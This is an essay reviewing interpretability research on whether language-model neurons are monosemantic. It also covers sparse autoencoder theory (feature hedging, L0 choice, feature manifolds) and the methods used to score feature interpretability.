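Cammarata now rejects both of the InceptionV1 examples that he helped make famous, though his essay, which the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, presents this as a working hypothesis. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also fires for V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

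This is decent evidence, because we wouldn't expect a neuron that merely combined cats with cars to respond to flames. Cat legs are harder to fit into this explanation. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata also revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. So one person could call this a monosemantic neuron for pointed shapes and another could call it a polysemantic neuron for things that look alike, while both agree on which images activate it.

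The car-and-dog circuit has a simpler problem. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, a later part of the network should read it back out, but Cammarata says that no later part does. He also knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

His alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and extends to related meanings during training. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. He also describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired on "pr", some encoded web addresses and Bengali text. These inputs looked unrelated until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" again.

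Under superposition, concepts can share a neuron because they rarely interfere, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because each grew out of another. In principle, a researcher can tell these explanations apart by saving copies of the model during training and checking which meanings appear first. Cammarata reports that he has found the growth pattern everywhere he has looked. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so this evidence would be much stronger if someone fixed in advance how long a chain may be before its ends count as unrelated.

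Cammarata's retraining experiments depend less on explanations of single neurons. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He made ordinary architectural improvements, kept the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the network had been mixing concepts because it lacked room, changes that added no room shouldn't have helped this much. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more mixing of unrelated concepts.

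That is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's messy layers. The evidence is weaker for language models, which have far more concepts to represent than an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

For language models, Cammarata relies on new counts. The jump from 1.7% to 90% got a lot of attention, but the three figures differ in the model, the unit or the test:

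| Result | Model | Unit | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | Neuron | GPT-4's short explanation predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 |
| About 70% (Hindustan Times) | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | Neuron | Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judges that it has one main meaning |
| About 90% (Cammarata) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | Pole | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

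The first two rows concern the same model, so the neurons haven't changed. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on 70% is only about four percentage points either way, so the gap must come from the method. Better tools surely account for some of it. But the old test was also much harder to pass, because the explanation had to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as when.

For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire on 10% of tokens, always for the same concept, with one in five firings ten times as strong as the rest. An explanation that correctly predicts when it fires, but predicts the same strength every time, would have a correlation of 0.59 with the neuron's actual activations. That is too low to put the neuron among the 1.7%, even though it has only one meaning.

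The 90% figure for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is a percentage of poles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In a model like Qwen, each neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second weighted sum that can have either sign, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation adds the reverse of the neuron's usual output. GPT-2 XL's activations barely go below zero, so its neurons have only one pole worth studying.

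A neuron whose activation rises for French and falls for dogs would count as having two clean poles, even though most people would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles respond mainly to one thing and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons will still respond to two unrelated things.

"One main job" is also fairly loose. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In a footnote, he says that whether such a neuron has one job depends on how weak an activation one counts, and he warns against treating the score as precise. Another 7% or so of the poles have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The breakdown has no category for two *unrelated* jobs, so a truly polysemantic pole would have to be among those they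 don't understand, unless someone had found a theme that connected its meanings.

### Objections and later evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. As Hindustan Times explains his point, a neuron for pointed objects could mean something else entirely when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

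Cammarata's footnote concedes much of the first objection. He thinks little depends on what counts as "one thing", and that the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is a fair position for studying circuits, but it is less helpful for measuring what share of neurons are monosemantic, because that share depends entirely on what counts as one thing.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLP blocks. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped firings that play the same role in the computation into "modes". They mostly set aside whether the texts that activate a neuron are similar. Most neurons had either one mode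 or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a big improvement on the 2023 explanations, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a description such as "French text, or dogs" would also score very well. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

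They also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the weak activations matter this little, it makes more sense to judge a neuron by its strong ones, as Cammarata does. However, the result comes from one model, and the experiment left one always-active block alone. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and found that many need a much larger share of their neurons than the 7.8% kept here. In Gemma 3, the share falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rises about twentyfold. So even if every neuron had one meaning, explaining a single token in a large model would involve a very large number of neurons.

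Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", even though the inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

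This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of superposition. A neuron always adds the same vector, varying only in strength and sign, so if it served two unrelated concepts, we would expect traces of both in its output. But the 1% is a share of the sampled cases, and it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that adds one concept when its sign is positive and an unrelated one when its sign is negative would never add both at once.

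Gong, Lai and colleagues, who still describe the mixtures as superposition, also found some evidence that they aren't arbitrary. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that polysemantic structure carries over between models with different architectures and training. Cammarata could take this as support, since arbitrary packing should differ between models, but superposition doesn't require the packing to be random. In the toy models, which features overlap depends on which ones occur together, and two models trained on similar text would learn from similar co-occurrence patterns.

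### A higher baseline for sparse autoencoders

Even if neurons were monosemantic, there could be superposition elsewhere in the network. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and each of the model's 307,200 neurons adds its own fixed vector to it. Even a single layer has 6,400 neurons, or four for every dimension. If most of these neurons have distinct meanings that later layers can read, the stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions. More monosemantic neurons would therefore strengthen the argument for superposition in the residual stream, where researchers train many of their SAEs.

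The consequences are more direct for an SAE on an MLP layer, because the layer's own neurons are the obvious alternative to the learned features. Suppose 80% of the learned features pass some test and only 2% of the neurons do, so the SAE looks indispensable. If a better procedure finds that 70% of the neurons pass, most of that advantage may be gone, though the same procedure might also raise the figure for the learned features. Measuring the new gap requires judging both sets of units again, with the same tools and the same definition of a single meaning, rather than comparing Cammarata's 70% with an SAE result from 2023.

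Neurons also need no extra training, so an SAE has to improve on them enough to justify training it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that adding individual neurons' output vectors steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword or similarity search.

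## What does theory predict as the dictionary grows?

The prediction depends on how the dictionary size m compares with n, the number of underlying features in the activations. When m is below n, an SAE can lower its training loss by mixing correlated concepts, and a larger dictionary should reduce the mixing. When m is close to n, one learned feature per underlying feature can be the best solution, but only if the L0 is right and the features are simple enough. When m is above n, the SAE can lower its loss by adding features for common combinations and narrow variants. These may be easy to interpret, but they don't add new concepts.

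Since n is unknown for real language models, we can't say where a given SAE falls, and superposition theory alone doesn't fix any percentage.

### One learned feature per concept

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, begin with a model in which nothing goes wrong. Every underlying feature is either absent or present at strength 1, all the directions are perpendicular, and each learned feature serves a single underlying feature. When underlying feature i appears, the SAE pays a loss of 1 if it has no learned feature for it, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. With $p_i$ as the chance that feature i is present, the total loss is

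$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\ \text{covered}} \lambda\,p_i + \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} p_i$$

Covering feature i lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency and $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, so the best dictionary of size m covers the m most common features. Doubling m doubles the number of features found, starting with the most common, until m reaches n, the total number of features. The interpretable share stays at 100% throughout this range.

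That 100% follows directly from the assumption that a learned feature never serves two underlying features. The model reproduces the power laws that researchers see when they scale up real SAEs. If $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from missing features falls roughly as $m^{-\alpha}$. But this is weak support, because Michaud and colleagues also get a power law from a version in which most of the dictionary goes to a few very common features.

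### Below n: feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few learned features mixes parts of the concepts it has no room for into the features it has. They call this feature hedging.

A small case shows why. Suppose a learned feature fires at strength 1 whenever A (say, dogs) is present. B (leashes) is present in 40% of those inputs, and no other learned feature covers it. A and B are perpendicular directions of length one. If the learned feature points along A + bB, it adds too much B on 60% of the inputs and too little on the other 40%. The average squared error is

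$$0.6\,b^2 + 0.4\,(1-b)^2$$

The error is lowest at b = 0.4, where the feature is the mixture A + 0.4B and the error is 0.24. A pure dog feature has an error of 0.4, so training favours the mixture. The best single vector for a set of inputs is always their average, which here is A + 0.4B.

A real encoder can also make the feature fire more strongly when B is present. This makes the mixing worse, because the best direction is then A + 0.5B, with an error of 0.2. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single learned feature on a similar case, where B was present in 20% of the inputs with A and never without it. The feature's B component was about a quarter of its A component, close to the 0.24 that the same calculation predicts.

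The result changes when B also appears without A, because the SAE's constant vector can supply the usual amount of B on every input. With a fixed firing strength, the best direction becomes

$$A + \bigl[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{no } A)\bigr]\,B$$

If A and B are independent, the bracket is zero and the learned feature contains no B. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the learned feature matched A, and the constant vector included 0.2 of B, which was B's overall frequency. If B is less common when A is present, the bracket is negative and the learned feature includes some *negative* B, which they also observed.

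A stronger sparsity penalty only sometimes helps. It removed the mixing in one test with positively correlated features, because a dog feature that contains some leash also fires on leashes without dogs, which adds to the sparsity loss. It had no effect when leashes occurred only with dogs, or when the two were negatively correlated, because the mixed feature doesn't fire more often in those cases. Giving the SAE a second learned feature removed the mixing for correlated features, even with a weak penalty.

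Hedging doesn't necessarily lower the interpretable share. If leashes never appear without dogs, someone who reads the inputs that activate the dog-and-leash feature will find a dog in every one and call the feature monosemantic, even though its direction is mixed. If leashes sometimes appear alone, the feature may respond to them weakly, since its inner product with them is 0.4. A test that looks only at the strongest activations could miss this response.

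The mixing should also fade well before m reaches n. If B is present in a fraction q of the inputs with A and never otherwise, mixing B into A's feature reduces the average error on those inputs by q², which is 0.16 for q = 40% but only 0.0001 for q = 1%. Larger dictionaries leave out rarer concepts, so each missing concept contributes less to the mixing. Many small contributions can still add up to a noticeable share. If 1,000 missing concepts each appear in 1% of A's inputs, they make up about 9% of the learned feature's squared length, spread over so many directions that their combined contribution would look like noise.

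To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 learned features to a trained SAE and continued training both it and an unchanged copy on the same text. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new features now cover. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 or fewer features. It shrank as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 features but never reached zero.

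In one case, a single added feature came to respond to CSS links in HTML. As hedging predicts, the old feature that lost the most in this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The measurement doesn't show how many features were mixed badly enough to fail an interpretability test, though, and a nonzero value at 65,536 doesn't prove that n is larger than that.

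### The rate-distortion-polysemanticity tradeoff

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, ask what it costs to forbid mixing altogether. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression. The rate R is the SAE's L0, and the distortion D is its average squared error. To these they add the polysemanticity of the dictionary,

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat v_i, v_\ell)\Bigr)$$

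where $\hat v_i$ is the direction of learned feature i and $v_\ell$ is the direction of underlying feature ℓ. A learned feature that lines up with a single underlying feature contributes 0, A + 0.4B contributes 0.14, and A + B contributes 0.5. Computing P requires the true directions, so it is possible only on artificial data.

The theory also predicts little about percentages, because the interpretable share depends on the cutoff for counting a feature as interpretable. Suppose every learned feature in a dictionary has the form A + 0.4B, for different pairs of concepts. If a feature passes when its squared cosine with one concept is at least 0.8, the interpretable share is 100%, but if the cutoff is 0.9, the share is zero.

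The main theorem concerns the lowest rate possible under limits on distortion and polysemanticity:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf\,\{R(\theta) : D(\theta) \le D_0,\ P(\theta) \le P_0\}$$

Here θ ranges over all SAEs of some class. By the theorem, tightening the limit $P_0$ can never lower this rate or the lowest distortion at a given rate. This is because every SAE that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so tightening the limit adds no SAEs to choose from. The same argument applies to any property one might require of an SAE. Requiring monosemanticity therefore never improves the best achievable rate or distortion, but it may leave both unchanged.

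To get an actual cost, Mencattini and colleagues need stronger assumptions:

- The underlying features are perpendicular, and each is either fully present or absent.
- The encoder and decoder have no constants.
- Every learned feature is a plain sum of underlying features, such as A or A + B, with no fractional weights.
- In a monosemantic SAE, the encoder and decoder use the same directions. (They prove that this one loses nothing.)

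For a monosemantic SAE that never activates a feature by mistake or twice over, rate and distortion then add up to a constant, the average number of underlying features present:

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert_0$$

If three concepts are present on average, a monosemantic SAE with an L0 of 2 leaves an error of 1. A mixed SAE can do better when concepts come in pairs, because one active feature can reconstruct both concepts in a pair. A monosemantic SAE needs a higher L0 to match the mixed SAE's error. Mencattini and colleagues give a lower bound on this increase, but their theorem assumes that no monosemantic SAE can match the mixed one at the same L0, so it doesn't prove that the increase is needed.

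They work out when there is a gap for three concepts and a dictionary of two, with up to two features active at once. Suppose the best monosemantic dictionary covers dogs and French and leaves out leashes. Replacing the dog feature with a dogs-and-leashes feature lowers the error exactly when

$$P(\text{dogs and leashes}) > P(\text{dogs without leashes})$$

Leashes have to be present in more than half of the inputs with dogs. This condition is easier to meet if the SAE can activate only one feature at a time, because inputs with dogs and French but no leashes no longer count against the mixture.

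The three-concept example doesn't allow fractional weights. At 40%, leashes fall short of the threshold, so the model predicts a pure dog feature, whereas the hedging calculation gives A + 0.4B. Real SAEs can use any weights, so they should mix concepts more readily than the example suggests.

Mencattini and colleagues also argue that co-occurrence drives mixing and that correlation is only a proxy for it. Their inequality implies that dogs and leashes could merge even if they were independent, provided leashes were present in 60% of all inputs. But this result depends on leaving out the constants. In the fixed-strength calculation above, the constant vector absorbs what independent features contribute on average, and only correlation remains. Real SAEs have constants, so I expect correlation to matter more than this argument suggests.

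In their experiment, 20 concepts shared six dimensions, and SAEs with one to eight active features were trained with polysemanticity penalties of different strengths. Lower polysemanticity came with higher error at a given L0, or with a higher L0 at a given error. Some of this tradeoff may have come from overlap between concepts rather than from co-occurrence, because 20 directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions.

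They then used the theorem to test the interpretability metrics that researchers apply to real SAEs. If one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, they expect a faithful metric to rate the first as more polysemantic. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, a score based on a language model's descriptions of features gave the opposite order in 89% of such pairs. The best metric, which tests how well a few learned features detect a labelled concept, gave the opposite order in 35%.

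The theorem covers only the best possible SAE under each pair of limits, so one trained SAE can still have lower polysemanticity, rate and distortion than another. It may have been trained better, or it may have a larger dictionary, which has room for more concepts. Mencattini and colleagues conclude from their toy model that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data. But in the same model, the lowest error of a monosemantic SAE is the sum of the frequencies of the concepts it leaves out, which falls to zero when the dictionary size m reaches the number of concepts n.

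### A wrong L0 mixes features at the right size

An SAE with enough learned features can still mix underlying features together if too few learned features can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. An SAE with five learned features and an L0 (average number of active features) of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One underlying feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the learned features for those four each took on a positive component of it. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

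The mechanism is the same as in hedging. If A and B are both present but the SAE has to leave B's feature inactive, A's feature can partly compensate by including a bit of B's direction. The SAE has learned a feature for B, but on that input the effect is the same as if it hadn't.

A larger test used 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that used the true directions. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

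An L0 that is too high also produces mixed features, because the SAE can reconstruct the input using more features than are really present. This did less damage than an L0 that was too low. Many learned features were still correct at an L0 of 18, while all of them were affected at 5. SAEs that began training with a high L0 and ended at 11 recovered the true features, but those that began at 2 never fully did.

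The correct L0 for a real language model isn't known, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure how much the decoder directions overlap on average, since features that share mixed-in parts should point in more similar directions. On the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also roughly where the learned features were best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

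I find the warning about very low L0 values convincing, but 200 is only a rough guide. In some tests, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely, so there may be no single value that suits every feature.

The right L0 should rise with m, which complicates any comparison between dictionary sizes. Suppose 1,000 common features are each present on 2% of tokens, and 10,000 rarer ones are each present on 0.2%. A dictionary that covers only the common features needs an L0 of 20, but one that covers all 11,000 needs an L0 of 40. If a researcher keeps L0 at 20 for both, the larger dictionary may come out more mixed because it has too few active features, not because of its size.

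### Near and above n

With one learned feature for each underlying feature and a high enough L0, a monosemantic dictionary can reconstruct everything, so mixing features no longer reduces the error. It can still reduce the sparsity penalty, however. Suppose A and B each have a learned feature and are both present at strength 1, giving an L1 norm of 2. A spare learned feature that points along A + B could reconstruct the same input at strength 1.41, which lowers the L1 norm by 0.59 and the number of active features from two to one. *Feature Hedging* cites earlier work by Demian Till on SAEs that learn extra features in this way, such as one for red triangles in addition to "red" and "triangle".

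An SAE is unlikely to run out of combinations to learn. With 10,000 underlying features there are about 50 million pairs, and every pair that occurs together offers a way to reduce the loss. The loss can therefore keep falling long after m has passed n, so we can't find n by looking for the dictionary size at which the loss stops improving.

If there are n underlying features and the dictionary has m learned features, at most n learned features can each match a different underlying one, so the share of such matches can't exceed n/m. At m = 2n, the limit is 50%. The interpretable share has no such limit, because a reader would probably accept a combination such as "red triangles" as a single concept. By Mencattini and colleagues' measure, however, a feature that points exactly along "red" plus "triangle" is as polysemantic as any other equal mixture of two concepts.

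When B occurs only with A, the same saving leads to feature absorption, in which A's own feature stops firing on inputs with B. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to get worse and hedging to get better as the dictionary grows, so there may be no size at which every feature is clean. In Matryoshka SAEs, the inner levels reduce absorption but hedge more, because they behave like very small dictionaries. In a toy model where every specific feature was equally common, giving the inner levels less weight in the loss made the two errors nearly cancel. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them.

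### Curved features can use up a dictionary

So far every underlying feature has been a single direction, but some concepts form shapes in the model's activations, called feature manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at Llama-3.1-8B's activations for sets of related words and found that days of the week form a loop and colours lie on a curved surface. Moving an activation along such a shape, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

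One concept can take up many learned features because each added feature can lower the loss a little, even when it represents no new concept. Suppose the concept is a circle in two dimensions. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct every point on it. But a point halfway between two of these directions needs both features, and the L1 norm of its activations is 41% higher than if it had a feature of its own. With eight evenly spaced features, the L1 norm is at most 8% higher, and with 16 it is at most 2% higher.

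Michaud and colleagues ask when an SAE would do this at the expense of rarer concepts. They let the loss on a feature fall as $k^{-\beta}$ when k learned features share it, and they keep the frequencies falling as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Training should then divide the dictionary so that one more learned feature would save the same amount anywhere, which gives underlying feature i a number of learned features proportional to

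$$p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to m. If β is smaller than α, the common features keep absorbing learned features, and the number of concepts found grows only as

$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple on-or-off features. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million learned features found only 3 million underlying features.

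Neither exponent is known for real models. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for artificial data on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. For α, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the learned features fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. But they report slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so α would have to be negative, which the model doesn't allow. They also give a second estimate for α, 0.07 to 0.34, which they base on the scaling laws of language models and call highly speculative. With that range and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would find between 6 and 9.6 times as many concepts.

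There is good reason to think the problem is milder than this. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength of the feature vary, so that the points filled a thick shell, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more learned features after about two per dimension. This is probably because an encoder can't easily distinguish a strong point in a nearby direction from a weak point in exactly the right one. A learned feature with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its own direction for points of strength 1, but within 63 degrees for points of strength 2, so it can't cover a narrow slice of the shape at every strength. Since real features do vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against runaway growth.

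They also looked for learned features with nearly identical directions in a layer of Gemma-2-2B and found few. Very fine slicing would produce such features, but their scarcity doesn't rule out coarser slicing. Bhalla and colleagues point out that features for different parts of a manifold needn't have similar directions.

Their own results show that real SAEs divide manifolds up. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 16. Reconstructing the manifolds took many more features than a compact representation would need, and some of those features were partly redundant. A compact representation would use about as many features as the manifold has dimensions, all active at every point. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Two expansion factors are too few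 to tell whether the number of features per manifold keeps growing with m.

The interpretable share could rise or fall. A feature for Wednesdays or for years ending in 7 is easy to describe, so a dictionary full of such features could have a very high share but contain few distinct concepts. Bhalla and colleagues, however, expect people who look at one such feature at a time to miss its meaning or invent a false one. That seems more likely when a feature covers an odd stretch of an unfamiliar shape than when it covers Wednesdays.

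### Predictions and how to test them

| Prediction | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|
| Below n, a larger dictionary has less mixed features | The interpretable share rises with m when researchers tune L0 separately for each size |
| Too low an L0 mixes features at any size | At a fixed m, the share peaks at a middle value of L0 and falls below it |
| A fixed L0 becomes too low as m grows | The share rises less, or even falls, when L0 stays the same across sizes |
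| Concepts that occur together end up in the same learned feature | Retraining the SAE on text that separates two concepts makes their features purer |
| Above n, spare features go to combinations and narrow variants | The share stays high, but the number of distinct concepts grows more slowly than m |
| Manifolds absorb learned features without limit | The number of learned features per manifold keeps rising with m; a plateau at about two per dimension would count against it |

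## How do researchers decide that a learned feature is interpretable?

Researchers usually call a learned feature interpretable if a person or language model that has seen where it fires can predict where else it will fire. Most methods require the person or model to describe the feature's meaning first. These methods test whether a feature is predictable, which isn't quite the same as whether it has one meaning.

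### Human judgement

Bricken and colleagues had a person rate learned features and neurons on a rubric without knowing which was which. Blinding keeps the rater from favouring the SAE, but the ratings still have no fixed chance level, because a meaningless unit's score depends on how readily the rater sees patterns. The features' ratings are therefore informative only in comparison with the neurons' ratings. The method is also slow, since one person spending five minutes per feature would need about 40 years of full-time work to rate a million features. Raters can also miss a feature's rare meanings or find a theme that joins unrelated ones.

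Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measure a feature's interpretability by showing a judge five short passages and asking which one doesn't activate the feature. Guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and averaged 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored lower, but its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can replace human judges when there are too many features for people to judge.

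All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation strengths, so the test can miss polysemanticity. If every strong activation is on French text and every weak one is on text about dogs, each question contains only one of the two meanings, and the feature can get a perfect score.

In a variant that can detect this, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the passages, ranked by activation strength. If the feature were simply on or off and had one meaning, nobody should be able to tell which passage that is. When the odd passage came from the weakest tenth and the others from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both on-or-off and monosemantic. A feature might still have a single meaning if it represents one quality by degree, such as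 how formal a text is.

### Simulation scoring

Simulation is the describe-and-predict method that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL's neurons. Its score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$, over the tokens of all the passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

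A bar means an average over all tokens. Predictions unrelated to the feature score about 0.

However, a score above 0 doesn't show that the description predicts the right tokens. The test set mixes strongly activating passages with random ones, so a predictor can score well by telling the two kinds apart. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked this on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. Predictions that gave every token its passage's true average activation scored 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160. A feature that fires on unrelated words in passages about one topic could therefore get a respectable score from a description of the topic.

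Simulation is also expensive, because the model must produce a number for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that scoring a million features on five passages each would cost $4,700 with GPT-4o mini and $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at July 2024 prices.

### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI developed two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, that need only yes-or-no answers. They cost about $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude, again for five passages each. In detection, the judge reads the description and labels each passage as containing the feature or not. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation strengths, and 20 random passages that didn't activate it.

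In fuzzing, every passage activates the feature and has some words marked. The judge decides whether the marked words fit the description. EleutherAI marked the words that activated the feature in 50 passages and random other words in 20.

A judge who always answers yes is right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71%, so EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two kinds of passage. Guessing then scores 0.5. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), uses a form of detection with the opposite imbalance. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench tests each feature on four activating and ten random passages, so always answering no is right 71% of the time, and a plain accuracy of 75% would be barely better.

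Even 0.5 can be too low a baseline. Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Nearly all the activating passages were centred on the token with the strongest activation, and the wrongly marked passages almost never had the centre token marked. Answering yes whenever the centre token was marked, without looking at the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged these passages.

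Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. With the wrong marks placed at random instead, the rule still scored 0.880. The language models may not have been using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Even so, 0.838 is not good evidence for the descriptions until someone compares it with the score for shuffled descriptions. Chen made this comparison for another judge, a commercial model called Jev, using simulation on passages cut at random positions. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions.

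In a detection test, a feature that fires on both commas and players' names in football reports could pass as "football", because the judge never has to say which words matter. Fuzzing should catch this error, but EleutherAI found that its judges largely failed to reject wrongly marked passages. Both tests are also weak at catching descriptions that are too broad. In EleutherAI's example, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the description "the word stop" passes easily because random passages seldom contain the word. Similarly, a feature that fires on several unrelated senses of one word can pass as a feature for that word.

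### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, use neither a description nor a judge. Their Tversky monosemanticity score looks at which other features are active on the same inputs. For each input i, let $B_i$ be the set of learned features that are more active than their own average in training. The similarity of two inputs is

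$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of inputs that activate it. A feature for bird wings should often occur with features for beaks and feathers, so the inputs that activate it should be similar. Inputs that activate a polysemantic feature should have less in common.

The score is easy to compute because it needs only the SAE's own activations, but it has no fixed chance level. Two inputs that activate the same feature share at least that feature. If each has 10 active features and they share no others, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.053. With 32 active features each, it is 1/63, or 0.016. A lower L0 therefore raises the lowest possible score. Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores for TopK SAEs with 10 active features than for those with more, and this higher minimum may explain some of the difference.

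Changing the dictionary size could distort the score too. If a larger dictionary splits "feathers" into several narrower features, two pictures of birds may share fewer active features even though the wing feature hasn't changed.

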